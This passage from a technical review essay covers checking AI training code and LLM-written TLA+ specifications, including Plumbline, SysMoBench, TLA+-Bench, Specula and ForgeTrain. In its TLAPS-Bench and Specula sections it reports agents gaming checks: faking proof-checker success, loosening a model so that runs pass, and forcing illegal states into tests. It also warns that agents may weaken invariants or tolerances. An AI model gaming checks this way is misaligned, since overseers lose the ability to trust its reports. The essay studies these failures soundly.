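| Text or training targets differed from the official release | 12 | 11 | GLM-5.3-Flash never learned to end its replies, because training skipped the token that marks the end |
| Layers failed under parallelism, packing or different kernels | 14 | 6 | Normalisation weights received eight times their gradient |
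| Failures depended on the length of the text | 9 | 1 | Memory use grew with the square of the length, and the run stopped at its second step |
| Optimizer updates were lost or wrong | 7 | 4 | In 16-bit precision, 92 percent of sampled weights that should have changed stayed the same |
| A resumed run differed from the saved one | 5 | 5 | The optimizer lost count of its steps, which changed the loss by up to 3.7 percent |
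| Conversion changed the model | 10 | 5 | Loading transposed a matrix in all 32 experts of gpt-oss-20b |
| Jobs on several machines hung or did not start | 4 | 0 | One communication step never finished, although every GPU seemed busy |

Checks that compare one part of training with a trusted reference were the first to find 29 of the 32 silent problems. Test runs of the whole recipe were the first to find 21 problems, only one of which was silent.

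These numbers partly reflect definitions and the order of the checks. The whole-run checks look for runs that stop, stall or become unstable, so they were unlikely to find many silent problems. Each problem was also credited only to the first check that found it. More convincingly, at least 16 of the silent problems were present in runs that had passed the whole-run checks.

The transposed matrices in gpt-oss-20b were square, so no test of their shape could reveal the mistake. Training started with a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell and the run passed. An experienced engineer might have noticed the high starting loss. A simple limit on starting loss would have caught this fault, but not the missing end token or the lost step count.

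Full training runs are still necessary. All nine failures related to text length first appeared in full runs, and most of them stopped or slowed the run. A check of one step on a few layers cannot show everything that can go wrong in a full model over many steps.

The smaller checks also reduce the computing needed for diagnosis. One job on eight machines ran out of memory as soon as it received longer texts. The step check reproduced the failure on one machine in about three minutes. Engineers then used one check of about half a machine-hour to trace it to an operation whose memory use grew faster than the length of the text. Wen and colleagues traced 50 of the 61 problems to specific code, but they don't report how much machine time a full set of checks takes or how much time the engineers spent.

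The researchers were the first to report only eight of the 61 problems to the software's developers. Another 34 already had a fix or a report from someone else. The total is therefore less impressive as a list of discoveries, but a team about to start training also benefits from learning about a known bug.

### What changed with each new model

Of the 61 problems, 28 arose in parts specific to one model, such as a new kind of attention or a new number format. Even so, the same checks and pass rules ran on all 13 combinations, without a new specification for each model. The way Plumbline connected to the software did change, including how it launched a job, which settings it tried and how it recorded the results.

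The specifications could stay the same because they hardly mention the implementation. A resumed run must continue from its saved state, whatever that state contains. An exported model must have the weights that training produced, and the gradients must match those from the model's published code. When the model changes, its developers also supply new reference code.

Plumbline keeps implementation details in the connection, which engineers or coding agents can rewrite without changing what counts as correct. This partly answers the objection that new models and algorithms appear too quickly for handwritten properties. However, Wen and colleagues don't say how long it took to connect a new model or framework. If it took weeks, a stable specification would be of little use to a fast-moving team.

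The evidence is also narrow, since all five models are mixture-of-experts language models and the study lasted about two months. Engineers can add a check after each diagnosis, so the set of checks isn't completely fixed. Adding checks is less work than rewriting old ones, but the collection will take more work to maintain as it grows.

### Where there is no reference

Plumbline gives a verdict only where it has a trusted reference. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had no Hugging Face implementation, so the step check could not give a verdict on its layers on any of the three frameworks. This left three of the 13 combinations without the most demanding comparison. Wen and colleagues consider using the model's published code for generating text, but that code covers only the forward calculation, not the gradients. Plumbline also compares changed settings with the framework's own standard recipe, but it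 records the result without a verdict because both use the code under test.

A reference implementation has a serious weakness if it shares code with the software being checked. Wen and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which comparing the same software on a CPU and a GPU missed 30 of 31 silent bugs. Plumbline can similarly miss bugs in the shared code when a framework runs the same Hugging Face code that serves as the reference.

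The need for a reference matters more to a laboratory that designs its own models than to an Amazon team that adapts someone else's, because a new architecture has no official implementation to download. The laboratory could still check communication, resuming and the optimizer step, whose references come from mathematics or from the run itself. To check the gradients, a researcher would have to write a slow, simple version of the new layer, much as ShardStore's team wrote a hash table. If the researcher misunderstands the idea in the same way in both versions, the check will still pass. This work is probably justified for an architecture that the laboratory intends to train at large scale, but it may not be for a quick experiment.

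A coding agent runs Plumbline's checks and investigates failures, and a second agent reconstructs each finding from the raw records. A human reviewer still approves the plans and confirms every problem. Wen and colleagues want to automate more of this process, but their results don't show how reliable the agents would be without the reviewer.

Each tool's developers ran its main evaluation. Amazon employees helped develop TTrace, Scalify and Plumbline, so even the successes on different software come partly from the same company. Wen and colleagues plan to release Plumbline as open source, which would let others measure its false alarms and missed faults. They report no trial of TrainCheck or TTrace on their 61 problems, so it is unclear how many of them a tool that needs fewer resources would have found.

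## Experiments on specifications written by language models

When there is no trusted reference to check code against, someone has to write a specification, and AWS engineers needed weeks just to learn TLA+. A language model can write a specification in minutes. If it did this reliably, even short-lived code might be worth specifying, because little work would be lost when the specification was thrown away. Since 2025, several research groups have tested how good generated specifications are, mostly in TLA+.

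### Four levels of correctness

A generated specification can be right in four ways, and each is harder to achieve than the one before:

- It parses, so every symbol is legal and every name has a definition.
- The model checker accepts it, having found no reachable state that violates the stated properties.
- It matches the code, so it allows the behaviour that engineers log from the real program.
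- It says what the engineers meant, so its properties rule out the failures they want to prevent.

Tools can test the first three. The fourth depends on what people want, which they may never have written down.

Suppose several machines share one storage system and only one may write a checkpoint at a time. An engineer asks a language model for an invariant, a property that must hold in every reachable state. The first line below collects the machines that are writing. The second is the invariant the engineer wanted, and the third is the one the language model wrote.

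```
Writers == {m \in Machines : state[m] = "writing"}
Meant   == Cardinality(Writers) <= 1
Written == Cardinality(Writers) >= 0
```

The third line is always true, because Cardinality counts the members of a set and no set has fewer than zero. The invariant therefore excludes nothing, but it parses, and the model checker will never find a violation. If the code has a bug that lets two machines write at once, and the language model has copied that bug into the specification, the logs will match the specification too, and it will pass every automatic check.

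Most empty invariants are less obvious. An invariant can hold only because the specification never leaves its starting state. It can also restrict only a value's type, for example by requiring each machine to be either idle or writing. Engineers can expose many of these invariants by deliberately adding a fault to the specification, such as letting a second machine start writing, and checking whether the invariant then fails. Plumbline's developers test their rounding tolerances similarly.

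### Specifications of existing code

In *SysMoBench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) had language models write TLA+ specifications of eleven systems from their source code. The systems range from small locks in an operating system to the 5,360 lines of Java that elect a leader in ZooKeeper, a coordination service for distributed systems. Each task lists the actions the specification must include and the details it should leave out.

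The researchers first check whether the specification has valid syntax and runs. They then use trace validation to measure conformance, the share of the code's logged actions that the specification reproduces without a mismatch. Finally, they model-check the specification against invariants that experts wrote for each system, so an empty specification gives a language model no advantage. Another language model translates between the names in the specification and those in the logs and invariants.

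The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, counting the best of five attempts. All four did well on a spinlock, a simple lock that a waiting thread keeps trying to take. Their specifications ran without errors and reproduced at least 80 percent of the logged actions.

The models did much worse on the etcd database's implementation of Raft, the protocol that CCF's engineers started from. This implementation is 2,159 lines of Go. Only Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a specification that ran well enough to compare with the code, and it reproduced 8 percent of the actions. Translating the code statement by statement, with a method from the specification tool Specula, raised this to 15 percent.

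Yet the translated specification satisfied 92 percent of the experts' invariants. A specification can easily satisfy safety properties if it describes very little of what the program does. A team that ran only the model checker would have seen this high score and missed that the specification was nearly useless as a description of etcd.

Newer language models do better. In 2026, SysMoBench's developers reported on the blog of SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers, that specifications from the leading Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models mostly compile and often run. They average about 46 percent for conformance and, according to a summary on daily.dev, about 41 percent for invariants. Some of the improvement may come from a change in scoring, because SysMoBench's current documentation describes checking each action separately against the logs.

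The main remaining fault is what the developers call "textbook modeling", in which the language models tend to reproduce the published protocol instead of the version in the code. Their specifications then include states the real system can't reach and miss states it always reaches.

A textbook specification can still be useful, since one of CCF's bugs was that it left out a check included in the original Raft design. But it would also flag every deliberate change to the protocol as a mismatch, and somebody would have to work out which differences were mistakes. Cheng and colleagues report that generated specifications did reproduce known bugs in five of the eleven systems.

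### Specifications from a description

A specification written from the code may copy the code's mistakes. Several experiments avoid this by giving the language model only a description in English.

In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) collected 205 public specifications and tested 30 language models on 26 of them, using the authors' comments as the description. GPT-5 did best among the five commercial models. All 26 of its specifications parsed, and the model checker accepted seven. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 specifications parsed and the checker accepted three.

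The other 25 were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some of their errors came from habits in other languages, such as ending lines with semicolons or using mathematical symbols where TLA+ requires keyboard characters. A simple program could correct many of these before parsing.

The researchers tried four ways of prompting the open-weight models. With three of them, the model checker accepted none of the 650 specifications. But the researchers attributed 97 to 99 percent of those failures to their test setup, which, for example, often couldn't find a module that the specification imported. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the prompts or the language models from those failures. With the fourth prompt, the checker accepted 56 of 650. A small DeepSeek model had 14 of its 26 specifications accepted, twice as many as GPT-5, although GPT-5 received a different prompt.

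*TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test built from 13 public repositories. It has 403 specifications that the model checker accepts, each with a configuration file that fixes the size of the system and names the properties to check. The language model receives a description of the system and must write a specification that runs with the original configuration file.

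Because the model checker visits every reachable state, its result is exact, but only for the size and properties it checks. The result doesn't show that the new specification behaves like the original, and 112 of the 403 configuration files list no properties.

The researchers evaluated six language models on 100 of the specifications, with one attempt each.

| Language model | Parses | Accepted by the model checker |
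|---|---|---|
| Three open-weight models | 7–29% | 0–1% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87% | 16% |

For the three commercial models together, the acceptance rate was 25 percent on basic specifications and 2 percent on harder ones.

In 64 percent of the commercial models' failures, the specification was well formed but its names didn't match the configuration file. For example, a clock specification failed because it introduced a constant that the file didn't set. When the researchers supplied the required names, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 16 to 26 percent.

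Acceptance by the checker was also weak evidence of quality. The three commercial models wrote 300 specifications, and the checker accepted 30. Nine of the 30 never left their starting state, and another nine checked only the types of values. Only the remaining 12, or 4 percent of the 300, checked anything about the system's behaviour. Empty invariants are therefore common in specifications written by language models, at least by models of that generation.

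Bisharat and colleagues also report a stricter figure of 1.7 percent, but it is hard to interpret. They replaced each checked invariant with TRUE and counted the original as meaningful only if the model checker then reported a failure. Removing an invariant that held should not make a run fail, so the test doesn't seem to measure what they intended. Putting a fault into the specification's actions would have been more informative.

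### Skill or recall?

TLA+-Bench found only 1,614 candidate specifications in public repositories, and a language model may have seen many of them during training. A good score could therefore reflect memory rather than skill. To separate the two, *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, October 2026) took 111 tasks from TLA+-Bench and replaced the original names of variables, properties and other parts with random strings. In one task, TypeOK, a conventional name for a type invariant, became Octvcq. The parser and model checker confirmed that every renamed specification still worked.

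Claude Opus 4.8 was correct in 28.3 percent of attempts on the original tasks and 18.2 percent on the renamed ones. GPT-5's success rate fell from 9.2 to 7.0 percent. Researchers usually take such a drop as a sign of memorisation.

Most of it came from the grading. In 78 of the 111 tasks, the configuration file requires at least one name that the description never mentions. A language model can guess TypeOK because so many authors use it, but it has no way to guess Octvcq. The team therefore graded the same answers again with a method that ignores names and compares behaviour, roughly like this:

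```
match the variables of the answer with those of the original
accept the answer if
    the original allows every behaviour of the answer
    the answer allows every behaviour of the original
    the original's properties hold for the answer
```

This method worked for 90 tasks. On those, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.4 percent with the original names and 35.3 percent with random ones, while GPT-5 scored 10.9 percent with both. The remaining drop of 3.1 points for Opus 4.8 could be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with a drop of up to 7.3 points.

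Grading by behaviour also closes a loophole. With the original configuration files, the model checker looks up an invariant by name but uses the definition in the answer, so an answer that defines TypeOK as TRUE passes. The new method uses the original author's definitions, so defining an invariant as TRUE no longer helps. It still doesn't check whether the original author chose the right properties.

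In a further experiment, the team trained two copies each of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma 4 31B on different halves of the tasks. Training on a task raised the score on it by about 8 points, so memory can clearly help. But renaming also lowered Qwen's score by 4.9 points on tasks it had not been trained on, so unfamiliar names seem to make the work harder even when there is little to recall. Gemma's score on such tasks fell by 1.3 points, which could be due to chance.

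This result is mildly encouraging for a laboratory's private code, because the better language models kept most of their score without the familiar names. But the evidence is indirect, since all 111 systems are public. The renamed descriptions kept most of the ordinary words that explain each system, as well as the names of well-known algorithms, and the structure of each specification stayed the same. A laboratory's new way of splitting a model among GPUs would have an unfamiliar design as well as unfamiliar names.

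The risk may be greater when a private system closely resembles a public one, because the language model might write the textbook specification and miss the parts that the laboratory changed. A laboratory could test for this on a few of its own systems that already have specifications written by engineers. It should grade the model's specifications by behaviour, or at least state every name they must use.

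### Proofs of finished specifications

Model checking covers a system of fixed size, such as three machines, whereas a proof can cover any number of them. In *TLAPS-Bench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a finished TLA+ specification and a property, and asked them to write a proof that TLA+'s proof checker would accept.

The hard part is usually finding a stronger statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. For the property that etcd never has two leaders in the same election period, the stronger statement is that every leader has votes from a majority and no machine votes for two candidates in one period. Two majorities always share at least one voter, so any two leaders in the same period must be the same machine.

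The researchers tested only OpenAI's models, on 70 properties from 12 specifications. A property counts as proved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. These are the results with each model's reasoning effort at its maximum:

| Language model | Properties proved, out of 70 | Cost of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31 (44.3%) | $329 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 (42.9%) | $1,086 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 15 (21.4%) | $5,602 |
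| GPT-6 Luna | 7 (10.0%) | $31 |

GPT-6.1 Sol cost about $11 for each property it proved, counting the cost of failed attempts. The full collection has 265 properties, and the researchers leave out most of those that agents have already proved, so the percentages probably understate what these models can do with an average specification.

The results also vary greatly between systems. GPT-6.1 Sol proved all 15 properties of one protocol for keeping processor caches consistent, almost half of all the properties it proved, but none of the 18 for ZooKeeper. GPT-6 Astra proved two ZooKeeper properties by finding a short statement about votes that let it ignore most of the system's other details. In most failed attempts, the agent either didn't find a strong enough statement or didn't finish connecting it to the property. The researchers recheck every proof in a clean environment because some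 agents made the checker report success without a valid proof.

An empty invariant is easy to prove, so a finished proof is little evidence that the property was worth proving. Even so, work on proofs can expose mistakes in specifications. Preparing the tasks uncovered 46 such issues, 35 of which now have fixes. An agent found that one of MongoDB's specifications let a single transaction that went through two routers read data as of two different times. Earlier model checking had missed this because it used only one router.

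### Property-based tests for Python

Researchers write most training code in Python, and language models have seen far more Python than TLA+. A team that writes property-based tests in Python also avoids needing a second language, as ShardStore's team did by writing its models in Rust.

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and ran it on 100 public Python packages, including the numerical libraries NumPy and SciPy and the machine learning library Keras. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The agent works roughly like this:

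```
read the code, its documentation and the code that calls it
list properties that the code claims to have
write tests with Hypothesis, a property-based testing library
run the tests
for each failure:
    decide whether the code or the test is wrong
    correct the test, or report a bug
```

In NumPy, the agent tested a function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, which has no negative values. The function sometimes returned negative numbers because it subtracted two nearly equal quantities and lost most of their digits to rounding. NumPy's developers merged a fix. The requirement that results never be negative follows from the distribution's mathematical definition, so it will stay valid however they rewrite the function.

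The agent wrote 984 bug reports. Claude Opus 4.1 scored them, and two of the researchers judged a random sample of 50 from the top-scoring 80 percent. They considered 56 percent of these valid, and 32 percent both valid and worth sending to the developers. Because the sample was small, the true share of valid reports could be from 42 to 70 percent. The researchers often disagreed before they discussed their judgements, which suggests that it's hard for outsiders to say what counts as a bug in a package.

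Results improved under a revised scoring scheme, which gave full marks to 21 reports, 18 of them valid. A team could benefit from reviewing only such reports, although it would miss any real bugs among the hundreds with lower scores.

The language model cost $5.56 per report. Maaz and colleagues estimate a cost of $9.93 per valid bug, which assumes that 56 percent of all the reports were valid, as in the sample. But the sample left out the lowest-scoring fifth of reports. If none of that fifth were valid, the cost would be about $12.40 per valid bug. Both figures are small compared with the cost of the time people need to review the reports, which the estimate doesn't include.

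False alarms often occurred because the agent misunderstood what the developers intended. For example, it wrote a specification that assumed a class in the package requests, which programs use to fetch web pages, would behave like an ordinary Python dictionary. The class's name and parent class made this a reasonable assumption, but a maintainer had explained in 2022 that it wasn't meant to behave that way. Research code usually has less documentation than a popular public package, so an agent would have to guess more often.

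Many properties of training code also have to be tested with a tolerance for rounding error, which the check for negative numbers did not need. An agent that can loosen the tolerance whenever a test fails may hide real bugs as well as remove false alarms.

Cheap tests could still change which code is worth specifying. The agent cost an average of $5.87 per module, so a team could delete the tests along with an abandoned experiment and lose little money. The code and its interface could also change, as long as the intended result is written down where the agent can read it.

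### Upkeep

In all of these experiments, the language model works on a system that doesn't change. Cheng and colleagues say they are still exploring how to measure whether generated specifications are easy to maintain. The scores also leave out the related work that people do. Adding etcd's Raft code to SysMoBench took one of the researchers four days, and most of the effort of adding any system is in the logging for trace validation. A team whose code changes may have to revise that logging too.

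A language model could avoid specification drift by writing a new specification from every version of the code. But it might copy each new bug into the specification, and the check would pass despite the bug. The model could instead edit the existing specification whenever a check fails. It would then have to decide, as CCF's engineers did, whether the specification or the code is wrong, and the easiest way to make a failing check pass is to weaken an invariant.

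A useful experiment would follow one system through a series of real code changes, some harmless and some with known bugs. After each change, a language model would update the specification. The researchers would measure how many harmless changes the updated specification accepts, how many bugs it still catches and how much time people spend correcting it. CCF would be a good candidate because its engineers have documented the bugs they found and kept a record of their changes to the specification.

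## Language-model-written specifications in working projects

A working project needs more from a specification than a benchmark measures. Somebody has to use it to find bugs, convince the developers that they are bugs, and decide what to do with it when the code changes. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which coding agents do much of this work. Given a repository, the agents write a TLA+ specification of the software, search it for violations and try to reproduce each one in the real code. Several of the same researchers built SysMoBench, on which Specula now gets full marks.

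### From repository to reproduced bug

The agents first read the software's code, tests, documentation, reported issues and past changes, then write invariants that the software should satisfy, citing evidence for each one. Some invariants come from a published protocol, while others are specific to the code. In Raft, for example, a write counts as committed only once a majority of machines have it in durable storage. Engineers can configure MongoDB to report a write as committed when a majority have it in memory, which is faster but less safe. An invariant based on Raft's rule would flag this as a bug. An agent found the decision to allow this in MongoDB's revision history and wrote a weaker invariant, that a server never reports an entry as committed before the entry is in its own log.

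The agents then write a model of the code, and the invariants determine how detailed it has to be. For Papaya, a hash map that many threads can use at once, the model includes the pointer stored in each slot, because one invariant is that no entry is lost. It leaves out the hash function, since no invariant depends on it.

The agents derive smaller models from the full one for particular scenarios by switching off or merging steps, so that the model checker has fewer states to search. In one scenario for the database ScyllaDB, a machine loses its vote while the cluster changes its membership. The agent chose this scenario because developers had fixed the related code several times, differently in different places. The scenario exposed a previously unknown bug that can leave reads waiting.

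The agents then add the logging for trace validation themselves. Once the model passes, they run the model checker on it. For each violation it finds, an agent writes a test that forces the real program through the same sequence of events, mostly by inserting pauses at the right moments. The test may not load an illegal state into the program, call its private functions or change its logic.

### Why Specula needs two checks

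An agent that has to make a model accept a logged run can cheat by letting the model do almost anything. This happened with the Raft code in Kudu, a storage system. When a follower receives entries from the leader, the real code deletes part of the follower's log only if the two conflict. The agent got a logged run to pass by letting the model's follower overwrite the end of its log every time. In the altered model, a delayed message could then erase an entry that the group had already committed. Model checking exposed the error because such an erasure violates the rule that two machines never commit different entries in the same position, and the agent had to find a more accurate repair.

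The whole procedure looks roughly like this:

```
until both checks pass:
    if the model rejects a logged run:
        correct the model or the logging
    if the model can break an invariant, decide what is wrong:
        the model:      correct it
        the invariant:  correct it, citing evidence
        the code:       reproduce the bug in a test
```

The agents made many mistakes that these checks could catch. Cheng and colleagues tried 48 systems, and the agents had to repair the model for every system and revise invariants for 36.

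The two checks protect better against false alarms than against missed bugs. If an agent mistakes a modelling error for a bug, it will usually fail to reproduce the supposed bug. If it mistakes a real bug for a modelling error, it will restrict the model so that the bad state can't occur. Cheng and colleagues expect trace validation to reject the restricted model, but it can do so only if a logged run contains the bad behaviour, and model checking is most useful for bugs that ordinary runs almost never trigger.

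The procedure also depends on the agent following the rules. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 39 false violations reached the reproduction step. The agent failed to reproduce 33 of them and dropped those claims. For the other six, it forced the running system into illegal states to make the test succeed. The researchers saw no such cheating from Claude Opus 4.8, their default model.

### What Specula found and what it cost

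The 48 systems are open source, with between 2,000 and 95,000 lines of code each. Specula found 249 bugs in them, of which 207 were new. Model checking exposed 200, and the agents found the rest while reading and modelling the code. The researchers reported 89 bugs to the developers, who have confirmed 68 and fixed 24.

Cheng and colleagues claim that Specula produces no false positives, because it reproduces the bugs it reports. Reproducing a violation shows that the program behaves that way, but its developers may consider the behaviour acceptable. The 68 confirmations are better evidence, although 46 come from just four projects. None of the 15 MongoDB bugs has been confirmed, and it is unclear how many of them the researchers reported.

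Checking one system took between 1.4 and 9.9 hours and cost between $19 and $168, with medians of 3.7 hours and $57. On five of the systems, the researchers also tried Opus 4.8 without Specula's procedure. It found two bugs, or three with the standard TLA+ tools, compared with 62 for Specula. Opus without Specula also cost about a fifth to a thirty-seventh as much per system, so some of the difference may come from effort. Specula found 10 of the 62 bugs when it used Sonnet 4.6 and none when it used the smaller Haiku 4.5.

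Some of these researchers had earlier spent months writing specifications of ZooKeeper and of Asterinas, an operating-system kernel, by hand. A few hours of computing is far less, even with human review, which took an hour and a half in the one case where Cheng and colleagues give a figure. But people also learn from writing a specification, as CCF's engineers did before they began to design new features with theirs. A team that leaves the writing to agents may not gain that understanding.

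### When the code changes

None of Specula's published results concerns keeping a specification up to date. The closest is a run on libgomp, the GCC compiler's library for parallel programs. Its developers wanted help with an unmerged patch that sped up barriers, the points where threads wait for one another. Specula found that the patch could lose a request to cancel work, so that some threads stopped while others carried on. It also found a deadlock in an older barrier, which had been in the code since 2021. The run took about six hours.

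A team could do the same for every change. At the median price, checking all of CCF's 16 sets of changes a week would cost about $900, less than an engineer's weekly pay. A specification rewritten each time may describe new bugs as intended behavior, so it would be safer to keep invariants that a person has reviewed and let the agents rebuild only the model and the logging. This looks feasible because Specula's components already exchange their results as files, but Cheng and colleagues don't report trying it.

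### Does the specification copy the code's mistakes?

The main objection to Specula's approach is that a specification drawn from code may record the code's mistakes as intended behaviour. The model of the code should include those mistakes, because correcting them there would hide the bugs. The objection matters for the invariants, which define what counts as a bug.

The agents took their invariants from several kinds of source, often more than one for the same invariant.

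| Evidence cited | Share of invariants |
|---|---|
| Code and comments | 87% |
| Issue reports, pull requests and security advisories | 74% |
| Earlier fixes, commit history and tests | 43% |
| Documentation and research literature | 20% |

So at least 74 percent of the invariants have some support besides the current code, which answers much of the objection, but not all of it. Issue reports cover only problems that somebody noticed, and whoever wrote a mistaken function may have written its test with the same misunderstanding. Documentation and research literature are probably the most independent sources, but the agents cited them for only a fifth of the invariants.

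Code can also contain evidence of its own mistakes. In libgomp, two paths wake a waiting thread, but only one marks that work is pending. In SONiC, an operating system for network switches, one module notifies the components that depend on it when it sets up a group, but not when it removes the group. An agent can infer the missing step from the code that includes it. When programmers make the same mistake everywhere, there is no such clue. The attention code in both Transformers and vLLM ignored the same GPT-2 setting, so a reader who knew only those two libraries might well have concluded that the setting had no purpose.

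It can be hard to tell an exception from a bug, as in another SONiC module. An agent wrote an invariant that a link's two gateways are never both on standby. Four times, model checking found a case in which they legitimately are, such as a handover after a failure, and the agent narrowed the invariant to allow it. Cheng and colleagues consider the final version correct, but the agent could probably have justified a real bug as an exception in the same way.

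The 249 bugs show that the invariants rule out some of what the code does, but the number of bugs they allow is unknown. A better test would be to plant bugs in a system, add comments justifying some of them, and count how many Specula reports.

### Drift in everyday projects

Most developers who use specifications with coding agents write them as Markdown files in plain English rather than in TLA+. The files describe what an agent should build, and the practice is known as spec-driven development. They are specifications only in a loose sense, because no tool can check code against them without interpreting the English. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues studied the practice in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026), using Reddit discussions, interviews with 21 practitioners and the spec files in 266 active public repositories.

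Most of those interviewed said that code and spec files had diverged in one of two ways. Suppose a spec file requires a login session to expire after 30 minutes. If the agent sets the limit to 60 minutes in the code, it has departed from the file. If the team later decides on 60 minutes and changes only the code, the file is out of date. The second case is specification drift, which the researchers call spec decay. A check that compares the code with the file finds the same mismatch in both cases and can't determine whether the code or the file is wrong.

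Much of the drift may come from implementation detail in the spec files. The researchers had a language model judge a sample of 1,000 files, and from this they estimate that 77.6 percent of spec files contain such detail. Three quarters of those name particular functions, file paths, data structures or library versions, which can change while the intended behaviour stays the same. The makers of these tools mostly advise against including implementation detail, but users do so because agents work better when they know about internal interfaces and local conventions.

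The study doesn't measure how quickly the spec files go out of date. In the repositories, 81.5 percent of them have only one recorded commit, but that doesn't necessarily mean they were neglected. Many describe a single finished change and nobody meant to update them, and moving a file hides its earlier history.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend recording the intended behaviour in a lasting file and marking implementation details as specific to one change. They also suggest turning acceptance criteria into tests and linking each requirement to the code that fulfils it, so that a tool can detect when one changes without the other. A person should write or approve the criteria even if agents write everything else. Many users read only part of a spec file or ask another agent to review it. If one agent writes the spec file, the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can appear in all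 three.

The benefits are uncertain too. Most practitioners found that agents worked more reliably from a spec file, but they couldn't separate the file's effect from that of improvements in the language models. When one team compared the practice with direct prompting, working from a spec file used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long, and the team could not show that the code was any better.

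### Measuring drift with questions

Amazon researchers have tried to put a number on the disagreement between code and an English description. Erata, Zhou and Huan (2026), in *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment*, work on old business programs that a company wants to replace, for which it needs an accurate list of requirements. Their method works like this:

```
a language model reads the code and writes questions with answers
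another call answers each question from the requirements alone
a third call compares the two answers
score = agreeing answers / all questions
```

One question might be what discount applies to an order of exactly 1,000. If the code gives 15 percent and the requirements give 20, they contradict each other. If the requirements don't cover such an order, they have a gap. A language model then revises the requirements to remove the contradictions and gaps.

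The researchers tested this on 15 programs, about 12,000 lines in total, written in COBOL, a language common in banking. They used new questions for each revision and measured progress with 911 other questions that they never gave the revising model. After seven revisions, agreement on those 911 had risen from 0.59 to 0.89. A model that only reread the code and revised the requirements reached 0.82.

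Revisions also break things. If F is the current score, π the share of failing answers that a revision repairs and r the share of agreeing answers that it spoils, the next score is

F′ = (1 − r)F + π(1 − F).

On the 13 programs that didn't depend on others, the first revision raised the score from 0.590 to 0.819. It repaired 63.4 percent of the failures and spoiled 5.2 percent of the agreements. If the repair rate π and the damage rate r stayed constant, the score would settle at π / (π + r), where repairs and damage balance. By the seventh revision, across all 15 programs, 21 answers improved and 21 got worse.

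Human reviewers judged 119 of 120 reference answers correct. The comparison verdicts were correct in 93 of 120 cases for the original requirements and 109 of 120 for the final ones, so some of the measured gain could come from changes in judging errors. An expert checked 30 edits and found that five had added false claims.

A more basic limit is that the reference answers come from the code, so a high score shows only that the requirements match the code. If the old program calculates a discount wrongly, the revised requirements will include the same error. That may suit a company that wants its new system to behave like the old one. A laboratory fighting specification drift would sometimes want to correct the code instead, because the specification may be right. It could still use the questions to find disagreements between the two, as long as a person decided which to change. Erata and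 colleagues tested programs that did not change, so it is still unknown whether the questions would find new disagreements soon after a code change.

### Code that comes and goes, and specifications that should change

If agents can rewrite code easily, a team might keep the specification and treat the code as disposable. Farchi (2026), in *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, tried this with a small program for bank transfers. The central invariant is that the total balance across all accounts stays the same after every transfer. A language model first wrote 106 lines of Python for single transfers. Adding scheduled and recurring transfers brought the program to 265 lines, but the invariant and its proof didn't change, because a scheduled transfer is an ordinary transfer when it comes due.

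The invariant lasted partly because it requires so little. The language model's interface definitions let a user transfer money out of somebody else's account. Such a transfer conserves the total, so the proof didn't reveal the problem, and Farchi noticed it only in review. The proof also covers only the specification. The program checks the generated code at run time by comparing the totals before and after each transfer. A similar rule for a training data pipeline might require that packing text into batches neither loses nor duplicates a token. That rule would survive almost any rewrite of the pipeline, but it wouldn't detect training on the texts in the wrong order.

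In research, the intended result may change. Young and Bjørner (2026) argue in *Theory Under Construction* that it should, because researchers rarely know the right formal description at the start. Building the software reveals gaps in the theory, and measurements expose false assumptions. A language model, however, will keep improving the code for the original objective after the evidence no longer supports that objective, so the danger in such a project is that the specification changes too little.

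Their system, Comet-H, treats the theory as a file that agents may revise, and each revision triggers new checks of the code. When an agent edits the paper or the README file, other agents check the document's claims against the code and the benchmarks. The research question may change only in small steps that keep the existing evaluation usable. Young and Bjørner produced 46 research repositories with the system. One contains a tool for finding bugs in Python programs, which had an F1 score of 0.768 on a 90-case benchmark, compared with 0.364 for the best alternative. (F1 combines the share of real bugs found with the share of reports that are right.) The benchmark tested the finished tool, so the result is weak evidence that revising the theory helped.

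The argument is convincing for the idea under test. A researcher who finds that a new loss function doesn't work should change its definition, and a tool that enforced the old one would be a nuisance. The argument is less convincing for the layers beneath, because a poor result for a loss function is no reason to change what all-reduce computes. Letting agents revise both the theory and its tests is also risky, because they can make the two agree without making either one right. Comet-H's small steps reduce that risk, but a researcher would probably want to personally approve changes to the intended result.

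### ForgeTrain: a new framework for every model

ForgeTrain, by He and colleagues, is an extreme example of disposable code. Agents start from an empty repository and write a complete training framework for one model on one kind of machine. The paper argues that a general framework such as Megatron-LM is slower for each model and machine because it has to work for all of them. That compromise made sense when code was expensive to write.

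ForgeTrain doesn't give its agents a written specification. Before they start, it runs a trusted framework on the same model and records the intermediate results, gradients, optimizer states and communication pattern between chips. It also prepares the test scripts, which the agent writing the code can't change.

In the first stage, every recorded array must match exactly. One version for eight GPUs passed all these tests and ran at about 80 percent of Megatron-LM's speed. In the second stage, the agents may merge operations or reorder additions, which changes the rounding, and the new framework only has to train as well as the trusted one. An exact match at the start makes later mistakes easier to find, because the code is known to have been right before the latest change.

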